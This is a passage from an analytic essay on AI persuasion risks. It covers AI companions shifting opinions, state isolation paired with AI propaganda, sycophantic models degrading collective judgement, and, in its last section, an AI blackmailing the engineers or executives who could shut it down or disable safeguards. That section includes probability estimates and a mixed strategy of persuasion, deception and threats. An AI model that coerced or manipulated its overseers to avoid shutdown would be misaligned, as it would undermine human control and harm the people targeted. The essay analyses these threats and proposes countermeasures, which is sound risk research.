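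Retention matters so much because its effect compounds over generations. In a hypothetical movement that gains members only through births, each couple has three children, or 1.5 per adult. If 60% of the children stay, each generation is 0.9 times the size of the last, and after five generations the movement has shrunk to 59% of its original size. If an AI tutor raises retention to 95%, each generation is about 1.43 times the size of the last, and after five generations the movement is almost six times its original size.

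Barnes does not think this requires superhuman persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than adverts do, but today this kind of influence is limited by the time one person can spend with another. An AI companion does not have that limit. It would meet one of the essay's tests of moderate ability if half of the people who used it for some months grew attached to it and it affected their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

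The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, and only about 5% of Americans switched from leaning toward one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a companion would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and called the numbers "very made-up". The timing matters because companions would take several years to spread and change society. If AI that could plan its own rise to power arrived sooner, persuasion would be only one of its tools.

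Isolation seems the weakest step. A movement would have to keep its members away from every other AI system, and from the people who use them, for decades. Most people currently use general assistants from a handful of companies, which have commercial reasons not to preach. A government could impose isolation by banning foreign systems and punishing those who use them, but much of its control would then come from coercion, as it already does in authoritarian states. AI would still add to that control by giving each citizen a patient, likeable assistant that promotes the official view. This combination seems more dangerous than either persuasion or force alone, because force removes the competing voices that make persuasion fail.

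### Worse collective judgement

A society could also lose some of its ability to work out what is true, and then mishandle a dangerous technology or a war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has raised this concern, and it is also part of Barnes's argument. It could happen without anyone intending it. Barnes points out that a company that trains its models on customers' approval will tend to get models that tell people what they want to hear, and so reinforce their misconceptions.

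Making many people's judgement slightly worse in the same direction can make a group much more likely to decide wrongly. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a shared source of bad information lowers each person's chance to 48%, the majority will be right only about 34% of the time.

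But the same seven-point loss does little harm if people start with better information. If each person's chance of being right falls from 65% to 58%, the majority is still right about 95% of the time. So this danger is greatest on questions where people are already close to guessing, which may well include how to govern a new technology.

The weakest step is the assumption that AI will make judgement worse overall. In the conspiracy experiments, models could talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. Barnes also warns that people have often been wrong to fear that society was becoming less able to tell what is true, and thinks that social media probably did not increase polarisation. Whether AI improves or worsens judgement depends on what companies reward their models for, which they can change. It is also unclear how anyone would detect a decline in judgement, since people would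 use the same impaired judgement to assess it.

Barnes estimated that persuasion as a separate problem was perhaps a tenth as serious as the more familiar danger of powerful AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Barnes also estimated that, if the risks were divided differently, about a quarter of the catastrophes caused by such systems would include society-wide persuasion. These are one person's rough guesses, but they suggest that the two dangers overlap and that persuasion may do most of its harm as part of the more familiar one.

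### Coercing a few key people

The blackmail simulations suggest a faster route, in which an AI system threatens the few people who could stop it or give it what it needs. Its targets might be an engineer who can switch it off, an executive who controls its access, or an official who could order an investigation. It would not need to win public support or change its targets' opinions.

Threatening several people is difficult because every target has to give in and none can tell anyone. Suppose each target, independently of the others, gives in with probability 0.5, reports the threat with probability 0.2, and refuses but keeps quiet with probability 0.3.

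| People who must give in | Chance that all do | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% |
| 5 | 3% | 67% |

The assumption of independence probably makes the plan look too easy to expose when colleagues share a guilty secret, since they may all stay silent. It probably also makes the plan look too easy to carry out in other cases, because one report would warn everyone else and might get the system shut down before it could act on its other threats, which would make those threats less credible.

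A system could also use different methods on different people, persuading those who are sympathetic, deceiving those who can't check its claims, and threatening only the one who refuses. That would reduce the number of threats and so the risk that someone reports one. It would still need the person it threatened to stay silent, and that person would know what was happening.

If a single employee can disable an important safeguard, an AI could get it disabled by successfully threatening that employee. Organisations can make this much harder by requiring several people to approve the change, and by letting staff report blackmail without losing their jobs over the secret used against them.
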